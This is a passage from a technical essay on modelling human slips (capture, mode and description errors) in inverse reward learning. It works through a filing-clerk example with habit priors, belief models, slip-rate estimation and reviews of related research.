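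The fit also depends on the mix of documents. If next month's work contains more contracts and fewer credit notes, the β from the calibration task will no longer match her overall error rate. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar problem with optimists, whose best-fitting β varied across reward functions.

Some recent work uses more than one β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (May 2026) criticises the standard model for treating bias as uniform noise, and adjusts β so that the learner gives less weight to choices that bias has probably affected. The paper covers human comparisons of two AI outputs, but its approach could also apply to demonstrations.

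*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (August 2025) uses one β for how well a person chooses a plan and another for how well she carries it out. This resembles the distinction between mistakes and slips, but both parts treat errors as random, with worse ones less likely. A clerk who makes a capture error has chosen the right plan but carries out the wrong one, quickly and without wasted movement. Neither β gives the learner a reason to expect that particular error after forty invoices.

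## Demonstrator models with a mechanism for each kind of slip

To expect a credit note in the Invoices folder after forty invoices, a learner needs a demonstrator model that separates what the clerk intends from what she ends up doing. In its simplest form,

P(a | s, c, R) = Σ P(i | s, R) × P(a | i, s, c)

Here i is the action she intends, which depends on her reward function R, and the sum runs over all the actions she might have intended. The second factor is the probability that she does a when she intends i. It depends on the context c but not on R.

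This formula is only a general template. Habit and a confusing folder name make people's actions depart from their intentions in different ways, so the second factor needs a different form for each.

### Habit as a pull, habit as a takeover

There are two simple ways to put a habit into the model. One is to let it tilt every choice:

P(a|s) ∝ h(a|s) × exp(βQ(s,a))

The habit prior h(a|s) is the share of past occasions on which the clerk took action a when the screen looked as it does in state s. The rest is the Boltzmann formula, so what she values can outweigh the habit if it matters enough to her.

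The other way is a mixture, in which habit either takes control completely or stays out of the decision:

P(a|s,c) = g(c) × h(a|s) + (1 − g(c)) × B(a|s)

B(a|s) is the ordinary Boltzmann probability, and g(c) is the probability that habit takes control in context c. That probability might be close to zero after a few credit notes and much higher after a long run of invoices. This puts Norman's account into probabilities. If she doesn't leave the practised routine at the branch point, her preferences don't affect which folder she clicks.

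Suppose the clerk has a credit note open, and consider only two folders. In the past, she has clicked Invoices 95% of the time when this list appeared and Credit Notes 5% of the time. Let Δ be the difference in value between the right folder and the wrong one, with βΔ = 3. Under the habit prior, Invoices has weight 0.95 and Credit Notes has weight 0.05 × e³, or about 1.00, so she clicks Invoices about 49% of the time. Under a mixture with g = 0.5, she acts from habit half the time and clicks Invoices in 95% of those cases. She acts on her values the other half and clicks Invoices in about 5% of those cases. Overall, she clicks Invoices about 50% of the time.

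Either formula also explains why she files invoices so accurately. For an invoice, the correct folder is also the habitual one, and the model with the habit prior gives her a 99.7% chance of choosing it.

The habit-prior formula can be derived from a model in *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021), in which a person seeks value but incurs a penalty for departing from a default way of acting. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her behaviour and the default. Her best policy is then the default multiplied by exp(Q/α) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, which is the habit-prior formula with β = 1/α. If the default is uniform, the result is the Boltzmann-rational model. The paper's example of a default is a clinical guideline. The default in its formula is the same in every situation, whereas a clerk's habit depends on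 what is on her screen.

The derivation fits capture errors rather badly because it treats them as choices. It assumes that a person weighs value against the cost of departing from her default, and gives in to the default only as far as this is worth it to her. A clerk who misfiled a note would then be making a sensible choice to save the effort of scrolling down to Credit Notes. Jarrett and colleagues offer their models as "as-if" interpretations of behaviour, so a learner could still use the formula for prediction without accepting this account of the clerk's mind.

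### Raising the stakes

At βΔ = 3 the two formulas are almost impossible to tell apart. Their predictions diverge when a wrong folder matters more, for example if the firm starts losing customers over misfiled credit notes and βΔ doubles to 6.

| βΔ | Demonstrator model | Chance that she misfiles the note under Invoices | Odds from one such click for "wants Invoices" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Boltzmann-rational, no habit | 4.7% | 20 to 1 |
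| 3 | Habit prior, h = 0.95 | 49% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3 | Mixture, g = 0.5 | 50% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 6 | Boltzmann-rational, no habit | 0.25% | 403 to 1 |
| 6 | Habit prior, h = 0.95 | 4.5% | 22 to 1 |
| 6 | Mixture, g = 0.5 | 48% | 2.0 to 1 |

(The odds assume that a clerk who wanted the note in Invoices would care just as much about getting it there.)

If she cares more about filing correctly, the slip nearly disappears under the habit prior but barely becomes less frequent under the mixture, because there her values have no influence while habit is in control. A recording may already be enough to test this, since some credit notes are for twenty pounds and others for twenty thousand. If she misfiles large ones as often as small ones, the mixture fits better.

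The comparison is confounded if people slow down when more is at stake, as they may. In Hardwick's race between a habitual and an intended response, waiting gives the intended response time to replace the habitual one. If the clerk hesitates over large credit notes, g will fall, and a mixture whose g drops from 0.5 to about 0.045 gives the same 4.5% as the habit prior. A learner that has the timing of each click can avoid this problem by comparing large and small notes that the clerk filed at the same pace, as long as higher stakes don't also make her prepare the right click faster.

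For an agent that will act on the result, assuming that habit takes over when it is really a pull is usually less harmful than the reverse mistake. If the learner assumes a pull when habit really takes over, three misfiled high-stakes notes favour a preference for Invoices by about 11,000 to 1, when they should favour it by about 9 to 1. The opposite mistake makes the learner too slow to infer real preferences. Starting from odds of 20 to 1 against a preference, it would need five such notes before it favours that preference, when one should be enough.

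A correct filing is also stronger evidence under the habit prior than under the mixture. At βΔ = 3, one credit note in the Credit Notes folder favours the true preference by about 197 to 1 under the prior but only 10 to 1 under the mixture. Under the prior she would hardly ever go against her habit without a reason, whereas the habit in the mixture itself picks Credit Notes 5% of the time, so the click could be an accident.

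### Acting well for the wrong mode

Mode errors need a change to the first factor of the frame, because the intended action is itself the wrong one. The learner has to sum over the modes she might believe in:

P(a | s, c, R) = Σ b(m′ | c) × π(a | s, m′, R)

b(m′|c) is the probability that she believes the device is in mode m′, and π is how she would act if she were right, with whatever small noise the learner allows. The true mode m affects her choice only through the context, for instance through an icon on the screen. But it fully decides the outcome, because the next state depends on s, a and m.

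Suppose again that Credit Notes is third of the clerk's five folders in name order. The list is in date order, with Payroll third, and she clicks the third line. Under epsilon-noise with ε = 0.05, that click favours "wants credit notes in Payroll" over "wants credit notes in Credit Notes" by 76 to 1. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that she thinks the list is in name order. If she wants Credit Notes, she clicks the third line with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.0125, or about 29%. If she wants Payroll, she clicks it with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.0125, or about 67%, so the odds fall to 2.3 to 1.

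The model also predicts the errors she would make if she did want Payroll. Payroll is fifth in name order, so when she forgot the current order she would click the fifth line and file some notes in whichever folder is now there. If she misfiles no notes this way over several weeks, it becomes less likely that she wants Payroll.

A belief about the mode lasts from one action to the next, so the learner shouldn't sample a new one for each click. Suppose the clerk is wrong about which folder is open for 5% of documents. If the errors were independent, twenty in a row would have a probability of about one in 10²⁶, and the learner would have to infer that she wanted those documents there. If a wrong belief carries over to the next document 95% of the time, the probability is 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 1.9%, which is low but still leaves an oversight as a plausible explanation.

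### Learning what someone believes

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, applied the same idea to a wider class of false beliefs. Their demonstrator acts nearly optimally given her beliefs about how the world responds to her actions, which they call her internal dynamics. The learner first observes her on tasks whose rewards it already knows and finds the internal dynamics that best explain her actions. It then uses those dynamics to infer her rewards on new tasks.

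The internal dynamics could be almost anything, so one version of the method narrows them down by treating each action as an attempt at another:

T_believed(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a_int) × f(a_int | s, a)

The left side is the probability she assigns to reaching state s′ after action a. f is the probability that someone who takes a expects the effect that a_int actually has, and the sum is over the possible a_int. When the clerk clicks the third line, a_int is a click on the line where Credit Notes now appears.

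Reddy and colleagues tested this on a 49-square grid with simulated users who had mixed up the four movement keys. One user had the same mix-up everywhere. Another's could vary with her position, so that "left" might take her down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. The learner recovered the uniform mix-up much more easily. In a separate test with a uniform mix-up, a standard method that assumed correct beliefs failed to learn the users' rewards, but it learned them accurately once it had the recovered dynamics. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach.

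A person using modal software is more like the second user, because her confusion depends on the state she is in. But a filing program has only two sort orders, and choosing between two candidates is far easier for the learner than inferring arbitrary dynamics. In either case, the learner needs known tasks with different goals. If it has data from only one task, it can explain any action as the result of a belief that the action leads straight to the goal.

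Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. The dynamics that best explained their play were slower than the real game's, as though the players underestimated gravity. A program then replaced each of their commands with one whose real effect was closest to the effect they presumably expected. With this help, the players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which wasn't significant. The players therefore seem to have felt a difference between what they did and what they meant to do. But the help also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes, so the improvement is only indirect evidence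 that the learner inferred the players' beliefs correctly.

The method assumes that a person's beliefs about the dynamics stay fixed. This assumption fits a player who never understood the thrusters, because that player's errors are mistakes rather than slips. But a clerk who forgets the sort order is wrong for ten minutes and then right again, so b(m′|c) has to rise after an interruption and fall when the display makes the order obvious.

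Evans and colleagues let an agent's beliefs change with what it sees. In one of their examples, an agent takes a long route past a closed Noodle Shop and eats at a vegetarian café. The route is evidence that the agent wanted noodles if it thought the shop was open, but isn't evidence either way if it knew the shop was closed. Their learner weighs combinations of beliefs and preferences, so it can infer that the agent either wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed, or had another reason for the detour, such as avoiding the temptation of a donut store. When forty people explained the same route in their own words, their three leading explanations matched the learner's. In both cases, false beliefs and preferences ranked above a plan to avoid temptation.

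The agent reaches the shop, finds it closed, revises its belief and walks on. The same kind of belief revision could represent a clerk who sees a credit note disappear into Payroll, notices the sort order and moves the note. In a model without belief revision, the clerk would seem to have changed their mind about where the note should go.

### Choosing an object that fits the description

For description errors, the wrong object should depend on how much it resembles the intended one. If she intends object o*, the probability that she acts on object o could be

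P(o | o*) ∝ exp(λ × sim(o, o*))

for every object o in view, where sim measures similarity from 0 to 1 and λ reflects how precise her description is. On Norman's account, only the features in her description should count.

Suppose Credit Checks has a similarity of 0.6 to Credit Notes, the other three folders have 0.1, and λ = 8. The clerk then picks the right folder 95.9% of the time, Credit Checks 3.9% of the time, and each of the others about 0.07%. Before the firm added Credit Checks, the same formula gave her an error rate of about 0.2%. The new folder raises her error rate about eighteenfold, although she cares about correct filing as much as before.

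A learner with this model discounts departures that a known kind of slip would explain and treats the rest as stronger evidence of what the person wants. One note in Credit Checks favours a preference for that folder by about 25 to 1, compared with 93 to 1 if the same total error rate were spread evenly over the wrong folders. One note in Contracts favours a preference for Contracts by about 1,300 to 1, because the folder's name doesn't explain the click.

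The similarity scores in the example are invented, and a real learner would need measurements. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, made comparable measurements for a different kind of error. Ten people steered a simulated robot with a sip-and-puff straw, an interface for people who can't use their hands. A hard or soft sip or puff either moved the robot or switched its mode, and the breath that the device registered wasn't always the one the user meant. The researchers measured two sources of confusion for each user. They showed her a movement or mode switch and asked for the breath that produces it, and they showed her the name of a breath and recorded the one she made. The system combined the two:

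P(action | measured breath) ∝ P(action) × Σ P(measured | intended) × P(intended | action)

The sum runs over the breaths she might have intended. When the most probable action didn't match the measured breath and the system was certain enough, it blocked or replaced the command. This significantly reduced the time people took and the number of times they switched modes.

Errors in breath control don't come from vague descriptions, but the same kind of table would work for folders, with a row for each folder the clerk intends to click and a column for each folder she clicks. Unlike the similarity formula, the table can't predict confusions with a folder created after the table was measured. The breath-control users also followed paths laid out in advance, which gave the system some idea of what a sensible next action would be. A learner that is still trying to infer the clerk's goals has less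 information to start with.

### Errors in goals, plans and actions

A recording of real work will contain several kinds of error, and a learner that models only one kind may mistake the others for it. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) combines three sources of error in one model.

The first mechanism in Alanqary and colleagues' model is goal confusion. At each step there is a small probability that the person's goal changes to a similar, temporary one, or that a temporary goal changes back to the original. The second is limited planning, which they took from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The person plans only some way ahead, acts on this partial plan, and plans again when she reaches its end or something unexpected happens. How far ahead she plans varies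 at random. Someone who plans like this can lock herself out of her house because she didn't think far enough ahead to take her keys. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, she carries out her plan without error. Alanqary and colleagues added execution errors, in which she does something she hadn't planned with probability ε_a.

In Norman's terms, limited planning produces mistakes, and execution errors are slips. Goal confusion could be either. Someone who stacks lettered blocks to spell "firey" may have briefly lost track of the order or may never have known how to spell "fiery".

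To explain how people interpret one another's behaviour, the researchers compared the model's inferences with those of human observers. In the first experiment, they analysed responses from 18 of the 20 people who watched 16 animations of an agent in a maze. The agent wanted one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one animation, it used its only available key on the first door to the red gem and then got stuck at the second. Observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they knew it could no longer reach it. The probability of the red gem also rose at that moment under the full model, but it fell under the Boltzmann-rational model, which favoured the yellow gem because that was the only one the agent could still reach. Across all 16 animations, the full model's inferences correlated with the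 observers' at r = 0.87.

In the second experiment, 32 people, 27 of whom were included in the analysis, each watched 10 of 16 animations of an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one animation, the agent meant to spell "pear" but built "paer" and later corrected it. Observers settled on "pear" once all four letters were in the tower, and so did the full model, which allows the agent to scramble its goal temporarily. The Boltzmann-rational model favoured "reap", because turning "paer" into "reap" took fewer moves than turning it into "pear". The correlation for the full model was 0.86.

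Simpler models did as well or slightly better on some animations. When the agent in the maze took a few false steps and then corrected itself, the Boltzmann-rational model and the version without limited planning matched the observers slightly better than the full model did. In the block experiment, other models did slightly better than the full model on both planning and execution errors. The researchers were surprised by how well the Boltzmann-rational model did on short-sighted plans, and suggest that random noise could account for these errors because they took only one or two actions to undo.

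The correlations need some caution because the researchers tuned each model's settings to the same human judgements they then used to score it, although the full model kept its lead across most settings. They also designed the animations so that viewers would naturally read them as showing particular errors. A model that agrees with observers can also still be wrong about a demonstrator. When asked afterwards, observers noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of maze animations with errors and 70% of block animations with errors, but they correctly identified execution errors in the block animations only 20% of the time. People can apparently infer the goal without being able to say what went wrong.

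For slips, the model's main limitation is the execution step. When the agent does something unplanned, it chooses among all the other available actions with equal probability, which is epsilon-noise applied to execution. In some of the block animations, the agent picked up the block next to the one it wanted. That is a directed error, but the model makes the neighboring block no more likely than any other wrong block. The similarity formula could replace the equal probabilities without changing the rest of the model.

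Goal confusion is a more promising starting point for capture errors. In the block experiment, the temporary goal is a random reordering of the letters. For the clerk, "file this credit note" could become "file this invoice", with a probability that grows during a run of invoices. Her actions would then follow the wrong goal until the right one returned. A mixture that redraws at each click whether habit is in control can't reproduce this persistence. Norman took the wrong turn and then drove all the way home, and a clerk who slips into the invoice routine will probably also carry out the next step after choosing the folder.

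The rate at which a demonstrator's goal changes back after a slip matters as much as the slip rate. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover for themselves. In 144 recordings, it counted 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal or subgoal, and players recovered from 916 of them. It found only 15 cases in which a player settled on a false account of the rules, and players corrected 11 of those. The count of failed attempts combines bad plans with bad execution, so it gives no slip rate. But it suggests that, at least in novel tasks, people recover from most errors, and a demonstrator model should be able to explain those recoveries.

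### Language models that propose the explanations

Each of these models requires someone to list the modes, the practised routines or the similar objects in advance. Language models could do part of that work.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a method in which a language model writes short Python programs that might have produced the behaviour in a recording. ROTE weights each program by how well it fits the behaviour, favouring shorter programs, and combines their predictions. In a grid world and a household simulator, it predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives. These included AutoToM, which has a language model propose beliefs and goals and then works out which actions would follow from them. In the grid world, ROTE also predicted people's moves about as well as other people did.

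A program can have a memory, so this method could represent a capture error. The short program "If the last ten documents were invoices, click Invoices" would predict many of the clerk's slips, but it doesn't contain a goal that the click fails to serve. Jha and colleagues wanted to predict behaviour, which doesn't require knowing whether a routine reflects what someone wants. For reward inference, the language model would have to propose each goal together with a way of missing it. The noise would also be a problem, because ROTE adds epsilon-noise to each program's predictions and so treats any slip that no program captures as random.

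*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models to generate the actions a person could have taken instead of the one she took. What observers infer can depend strongly on which alternatives they consider, and standard tests of inverse planning models supply those alternatives in advance. The same technique might help with description errors. Given a screenshot and a click on Credit Checks, a language model could propose that the clerk meant to click Credit Notes, and the learner could then weigh that proposal like any other.

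*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that infers goals without a fixed list. In simulation, its first guess was right 57.5% of the time, and 75% to 79% of the time when it could ask questions. An open list helps when the person wants something nobody thought of, but it can make slips more misleading. If the list has only three sensible goals, perhaps none of them fits a misfiled credit note and the learner has to treat it as an error, whereas a language model can nearly always propose a goal that the click would serve.

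Some recent work on goal inference leaves out slips altogether. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) assumes that people "always act rationally, make no mistakes". Its robot steers the interaction towards situations where the person's next action best distinguishes between her possible goals. When two routines share their first steps, the most informative situation is the point where they separate, which is also where capture errors happen. With the clerk, this robot would give the most weight to the click that she is most likely to get wrong.

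## Estimating slip rates that depend on context

A demonstrator model with a habit term needs separate estimates of how often habit takes over after five invoices and after forty. The slip rate is the number of slips divided by the number of opportunities to slip. A recording of the clerk's work shows the opportunities, but counting the slips also requires knowing what she meant to do each time. Psychologists avoid this problem by setting the task themselves, so their experiments are the best source of evidence on what makes slips more frequent.

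### Interruptions of a few seconds

*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) reports an experiment in which 300 students repeatedly worked through seven steps in a fixed order. The letters of the word UNRAVEL gave the order, so students could hardly forget it. At each step they saw a letter and a digit and answered one question about them, such as whether a character was red or yellow. Each step had its own pair of answer keys, so every keypress showed which step the student believed came next. The experimenters could therefore distinguish choosing the wrong step from answering the right step incorrectly.

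About every six steps, the task disappeared and the students had to type a few characters before going on. On the first step after interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, they chose the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on the next few steps. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step took, raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. The effect was gone by the second step, and the interruptions didn't make students more likely to answer the right step incorrectly. Students also hardly slowed down, taking 3.04 seconds over a step instead of 2.73 after the longer interruptions and showing no reliable difference after the shorter ones, so a learner can't rely on pauses to detect that someone has lost her place.

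When students chose the wrong step, it was usually next to the right one. They tended to repeat the step they had just done after an interruption and to skip a step at other times. After the shorter interruptions, though, the difference between repeating and skipping wasn't significant. Context therefore affected the direction of the error as well as its rate. If the clerk's work is similar, she is more likely to type the date twice after a phone call and to skip checking the customer's name when nobody has disturbed her.

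The comparison between interrupted and uninterrupted steps is more useful to a learner than the error rates themselves, because the experimenters told anyone who scored above 90% to go faster. This probably made errors more common than they would be in an office.

### The step after the job feels finished

Some errors are common even without an interruption. People leave their change in a vending machine or the original in a photocopier because they have already got what they came for. Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008) studied such errors with a simulated doughnut machine in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*. Participants set up five compartments in sequence, started the machine, read a report on the finished doughnuts and then had to clean the machine before fetching the next order. In some trials, a packing task interrupted them for 75 seconds.

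The experimenters counted three kinds of error among the 31 participants they analysed: forgetting to clean the machine, going to the wrong compartment, and entering settings in the right compartment without activating it first. The last resembles a mode error.

| Error | Just after an interruption | Interruption earlier in the task | No interruption | First rate divided by last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
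| Forgetting to clean the machine | 29.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Going to the wrong compartment | 22.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 38 |
| Not activating the compartment | 3.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.8 |

Li and colleagues explain the first two rows by supposing that each step reminds the person of the next. An interruption breaks that link, but if it comes earlier in the task, the person has time to get back into the sequence before the last step. The differences in the third row weren't significant, and Li and colleagues suggest that activating a compartment doesn't depend on such reminders.

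That doesn't show that interruptions leave mode errors unaffected. The packing task always began after participants had finished with one compartment and before they had activated another, so they had no mode to remember while they packed. A clerk who takes a call after re-sorting her folders does have a mode to remember. The row is also based on only three errors immediately after an interruption. The position of the step mattered far more. Participants failed to activate the first compartment about 34% of the time, against about 4% for the other four, so a model needs more than one slip rate even for a single type of omission on a single device.

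Suppose the clerk must mark the original invoice as cancelled after she files a credit note, when the next document is already waiting. If she often leaves the invoice unmarked, a learner that assumes random noise may infer that she doesn't care whether customers are billed twice.

Earlier work that Li and colleagues review suggests that such a learner should also record a person's working memory capacity, what else they have to remember, and when reminders appear. In a game devised by Byrne and Bovair (1997), players had to switch off a tracking device after destroying an enemy ship. Players with a large working memory and nothing else to remember forgot about 15% of the time, while players with a small one who also had to memorise letters forgot about 75% of the time. A reminder just before the last step eliminated the error, but an earlier one had no reliable effect. Praise, reports of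 poor performance and retraining helped no more than practice alone. The Boltzmann formula implies that errors become rarer when people have more reason to avoid them, so praise and reports of poor performance should have helped more than practice alone, although they may have been weak incentives.

### Multiplying a base rate

Engineers who assess the safety of control rooms have long needed error rates for conditions that nobody has measured directly. In human reliability analysis, they commonly start from a base rate for a type of task and multiply it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely, such as haste or a confusing display:

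slip rate = base rate × factor for condition 1 × factor for condition 2 × …

Multiplying a base slip rate by a factor for each condition is attractive for a learner because a few factors cover many combinations of conditions, but it can produce impossible rates. In the doughnut experiment, participants went to the wrong compartment 0.6% of the time without an interruption and 22.6% of the time just after one, so the factor for an interruption is about 38. They forgot to clean the machine 8.6% of the time without an interruption, and multiplying that by 38 gives a slip rate of more than 300%.

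Multiplying odds instead of probabilities avoids the impossible figure. An interruption raises the odds of going to the wrong compartment about 48-fold. Applying the same factor to the odds of forgetting to clean the machine gives a predicted rate of 82% for interrupted participants, but they forgot only 29.8% of the time. The factor from one step therefore doesn't carry over to another, even with the same people, device and interruption. Chance may explain some of the gap, since the 0.6% comes from only eight errors, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

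A learner can allow for this with a logistic regression, a standard formula for probabilities that depend on several conditions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂

Here p is the slip rate. For the clerk, x₁ could be 1 after a long run of invoices and 0 otherwise, and x₂ could be 1 just after an interruption and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ give the effect of each condition alone, and w₃ corrects the prediction when both hold. Fitting the model to the doughnut figures, with x₁ marking the cleaning step, gives a w₃ of about −2.4, which lowers the predicted slip rate from 82% to the observed 30%. But estimating each such correction requires data from occasions when both conditions held, which are rarer than occasions when only one did.

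A model of slip rates needs a separate term for practice. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues asked a new group to clean the machine in only a third of the trials, and told them at the start of the trial when it was necessary. On those trials people forgot about 27% of the time, compared with 16% in the first experiment. The new group had less practice at the step, but they also had to remember the notice from the start of the trial, so the difference may not be due to practice alone.

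### Too few slips to count

Rare slips take a long time to measure. If the true rate is 1%, a learner needs about 1,600 occasions before the standard error of its estimate falls to a quarter of the rate. A clerk who handles three credit notes a morning would take more than 500 mornings to reach that number. Laboratories have the same problem. Altmann and colleagues point out that Botvinick and Bylsma needed people to make 50 cups of coffee to get enough errors to analyse.

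Even high slip rates are hard to estimate precisely from small samples. In the earlier example, the clerk misfiled 26 of the 40 credit notes that followed long runs of invoices and 4 of the other 60. The 95% confidence intervals for her slip rate are about 50% to 78% after a long run and about 3% to 16% otherwise. The learner can be confident that the run matters, but dividing the 40 notes much further, for example by time of day, would leave too few in each group to learn from.

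One remedy is to begin with an average over many people and adjust it for each new person. How fast to adjust depends on how much people differ, and in the doughnut experiment they differed a great deal. After an interruption just before the last step, the average rate of forgetting was 29.8%, with a standard deviation between participants of 32.5 percentage points. Some of that spread is chance, because each participant had only four such trials. Subtracting the chance part leaves a standard deviation of about 27 points in the underlying rates. If those rates follow a beta distribution, a usual choice for unknown probabilities, the best estimate for a new person who has forgotten k times in n trials is about

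(k + 0.58) / (n + 1.94)

The group average should therefore get about as much weight as two observations of the person. The estimated rate is then about 10% for someone who never forgot in four trials and about 77% for someone who forgot in all four. A learner that assigned everyone the average of 29.8% would be badly wrong about both.

A slip rate is also hard to estimate for someone who omits a step every time, because she may not be forgetting it. Li and colleagues dropped two participants who never cleaned the machine, suspecting that they hadn't understood the procedure. The researchers could make that decision because they had written the procedure. A learner watching a clerk who always omits a step would have to consider that the clerk might not know about it or might not want to do it.

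### Logs from tasks with a known procedure

A program that can check actions against the correct procedure can count errors automatically. In Riofrío-Luzcando, Ramírez and Berrocal-Lobo (2017), *Predicting Student Actions in a Procedural Training Environment*, 85 forestry students carried out a biotechnology exercise of about 120 actions in a virtual laboratory. A tutoring program checked each action, blocking some of the wrong ones and allowing others. The logs contained 14,943 events.

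The researchers turned the logs into a network of states. Each state represents the situation after an event, and each link between states is labeled with the share of students who took it. The slip rate at a state is the share who went from there to an error state. In an excerpt based on some of the students, 40% tried to add a substance before turning on the shaker, and 70% failed to adjust the acidity of the mixture. For errors that the program blocked, the network also records how many times students repeated the same wrong action before moving on.

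The links preserve the direction of each error, which a single error rate does not. Of the 532 states in the network for all 85 students, 417 arose from errors. The researchers tested such networks by building them from 90% of the students and using them to predict the other students' events, repeating this for 150 random splits. The best version, which first grouped students with similar sequences of events, gave the event that came next an average probability of about 64%. That figure includes correct actions, so it doesn't measure how well the network predicts errors.

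The students were also beginners, so one who left the acidity alone may have forgotten about it or never realised that it mattered, and the log would look the same either way. For the clerk, the firm could run a similar check on a batch of old documents whose proper folders it already knows. Her misfiled credit notes would provide labelled errors from her own routine, but the labels wouldn't show which errors were slips. The network would need separate states for a credit note that follows forty invoices and one that follows five, because a state that records only the last event can't represent a long run.

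### Why lowering β doesn't describe a slip

Without a known procedure, a learner has to estimate error rates and the right behaviour together. The simplest way to make the Boltzmann-rational model depend on context is to lower β wherever the person makes more errors. The model then matches how often the person makes errors, but still mispredicts which errors they make.

For the 40 credit notes that follow long runs of invoices, with five folders and a value gap of 1, a β of about 0.77 gives the clerk a 35% chance of choosing correctly, which matches the record. But the formula then predicts six or seven notes in each of the four wrong folders, whereas she put all 26 misfiled notes in Invoices. If β is zero or positive, a wrong folder can't be more likely than the right one. Even with a negative β, which would mean that she favours worse outcomes, none of the four equally bad folders can have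 a probability above 25%.

At 0.77, each click is only about 2.2-to-1 evidence for the folder she chose, but after all 40 notes the learner's odds still favour Invoices by about 10,000 to 1. A learner given her slip rate for this context, where she clicks Invoices 65% of the time even when she wants Credit Notes, reaches the opposite conclusion. For this learner, each slip is about 1.5-to-1 evidence for Invoices, but each correct filing is 28-to-1 evidence for Credit Notes, because a clerk who wanted the notes in Invoices would hardly ever put one in Credit Notes. The 14 correct filings therefore outweigh the 26 slips, and the final odds are roughly 10¹⁶ to 1 for Credit Notes.

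The UNRAVEL experiment shows another weakness of using a single β for each context. Interruptions made students choose the wrong step more often, but when students chose the right step, they answered it as accurately as before. A lower β after an interruption would predict more errors of both kinds. A step's difficulty is also a poor guide to how often students lose their place. Deciding whether a letter was near the start of the alphabet took longer and led to more wrong answers than deciding whether a character was red, but students lost their place about equally often at both steps.

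Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a model of this kind. It replaces the constant β with

β(s) = θ · φ(s)

where φ(s) is a list of numbers that describe the state and θ is a list of weights that the learner estimates. If the description of the state included the number of invoices since the last credit note, β could fall as the run grew longer. In a small grid world, the method recovered the weights of simulated agents that behaved exactly as the model assumes. Lerner also designed tests with recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup, but didn't run them, so there is no evidence yet that β(s) describes people better than a constant.

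Lerner notes that with data from one person, the weights for β and the weights for the reward are interchangeable. The method therefore needs several people who share a goal but differ in where they are careless.

### Learning from several demonstrators

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, also rely on such differences. Their method, ILEED, copies behaviour and doesn't infer a reward. It assumes that everyone is trying to follow the same good policy π*, and that demonstrator i succeeds in state s to a degree ρᵢ(s) between 0 and 1:

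P(a | s, i) = ρᵢ(s) × π*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / n

An expertise of 1 means that the person follows the good policy exactly, and 0 means that she picks at random among the n available actions. The algorithm represents each person by a list of skills and each state by how much it requires each skill, then combines the two to get ρᵢ(s), the expertise of person i in state s. It estimates the skills, the requirements and the policy together, without being told who is good at what.

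This works well when the bad demonstrators really are erratic. In one grid world with moving obstacles, nine of ten simulated demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. Ordinary copying earned 0.18 out of a possible reward of 1, while ILEED earned 0.91. In a task where people steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod, ILEED scored an average of 66.4 out of 100 across seven mixtures of demonstrators, and the best method that ignored their identities scored 61.6. From records of chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players in order of rating without access to their ratings.

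In those three experiments, Beliaev and colleagues gave each person a single expertise value, because letting expertise vary by state did not improve the results. State dependence mattered only in a fourth experiment, where three simulated demonstrators had to complete three different tasks in succession and each had mastered one of them. When they acted almost at random in the other two tasks, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When all three demonstrators were good at every task, ILEED scored slightly lower than they did, at 0.89 against 0.94. This was the most favourable test for the formula, because the demonstrators made exactly the kind of errors it assumes.

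The formula has the same fault as a lower β, because it divides errors equally among all the actions. Fitting the expertise can even make the inference worse. There are two possible explanations for how the clerk files notes after long runs of invoices. She could be an inexpert filer who wants Credit Notes and whose errors all landed in Invoices by a strange coincidence, or a fairly expert filer who wants Invoices and is right 65% of the time. If the learner chooses the best expertise value for each explanation, the second fits the 40 notes about 17 million times better.

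Demonstrations from more clerks would help only if the clerks slipped in different places. A clerk who works mainly on credit notes has no habit of clicking Invoices, so her filings could correct the shared policy. But clerks in the same office usually see the same list and handle the same large volume of invoices. When they all slip in the same direction, their agreement looks like evidence of the right policy.

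### Flagging suspicious actions one at a time

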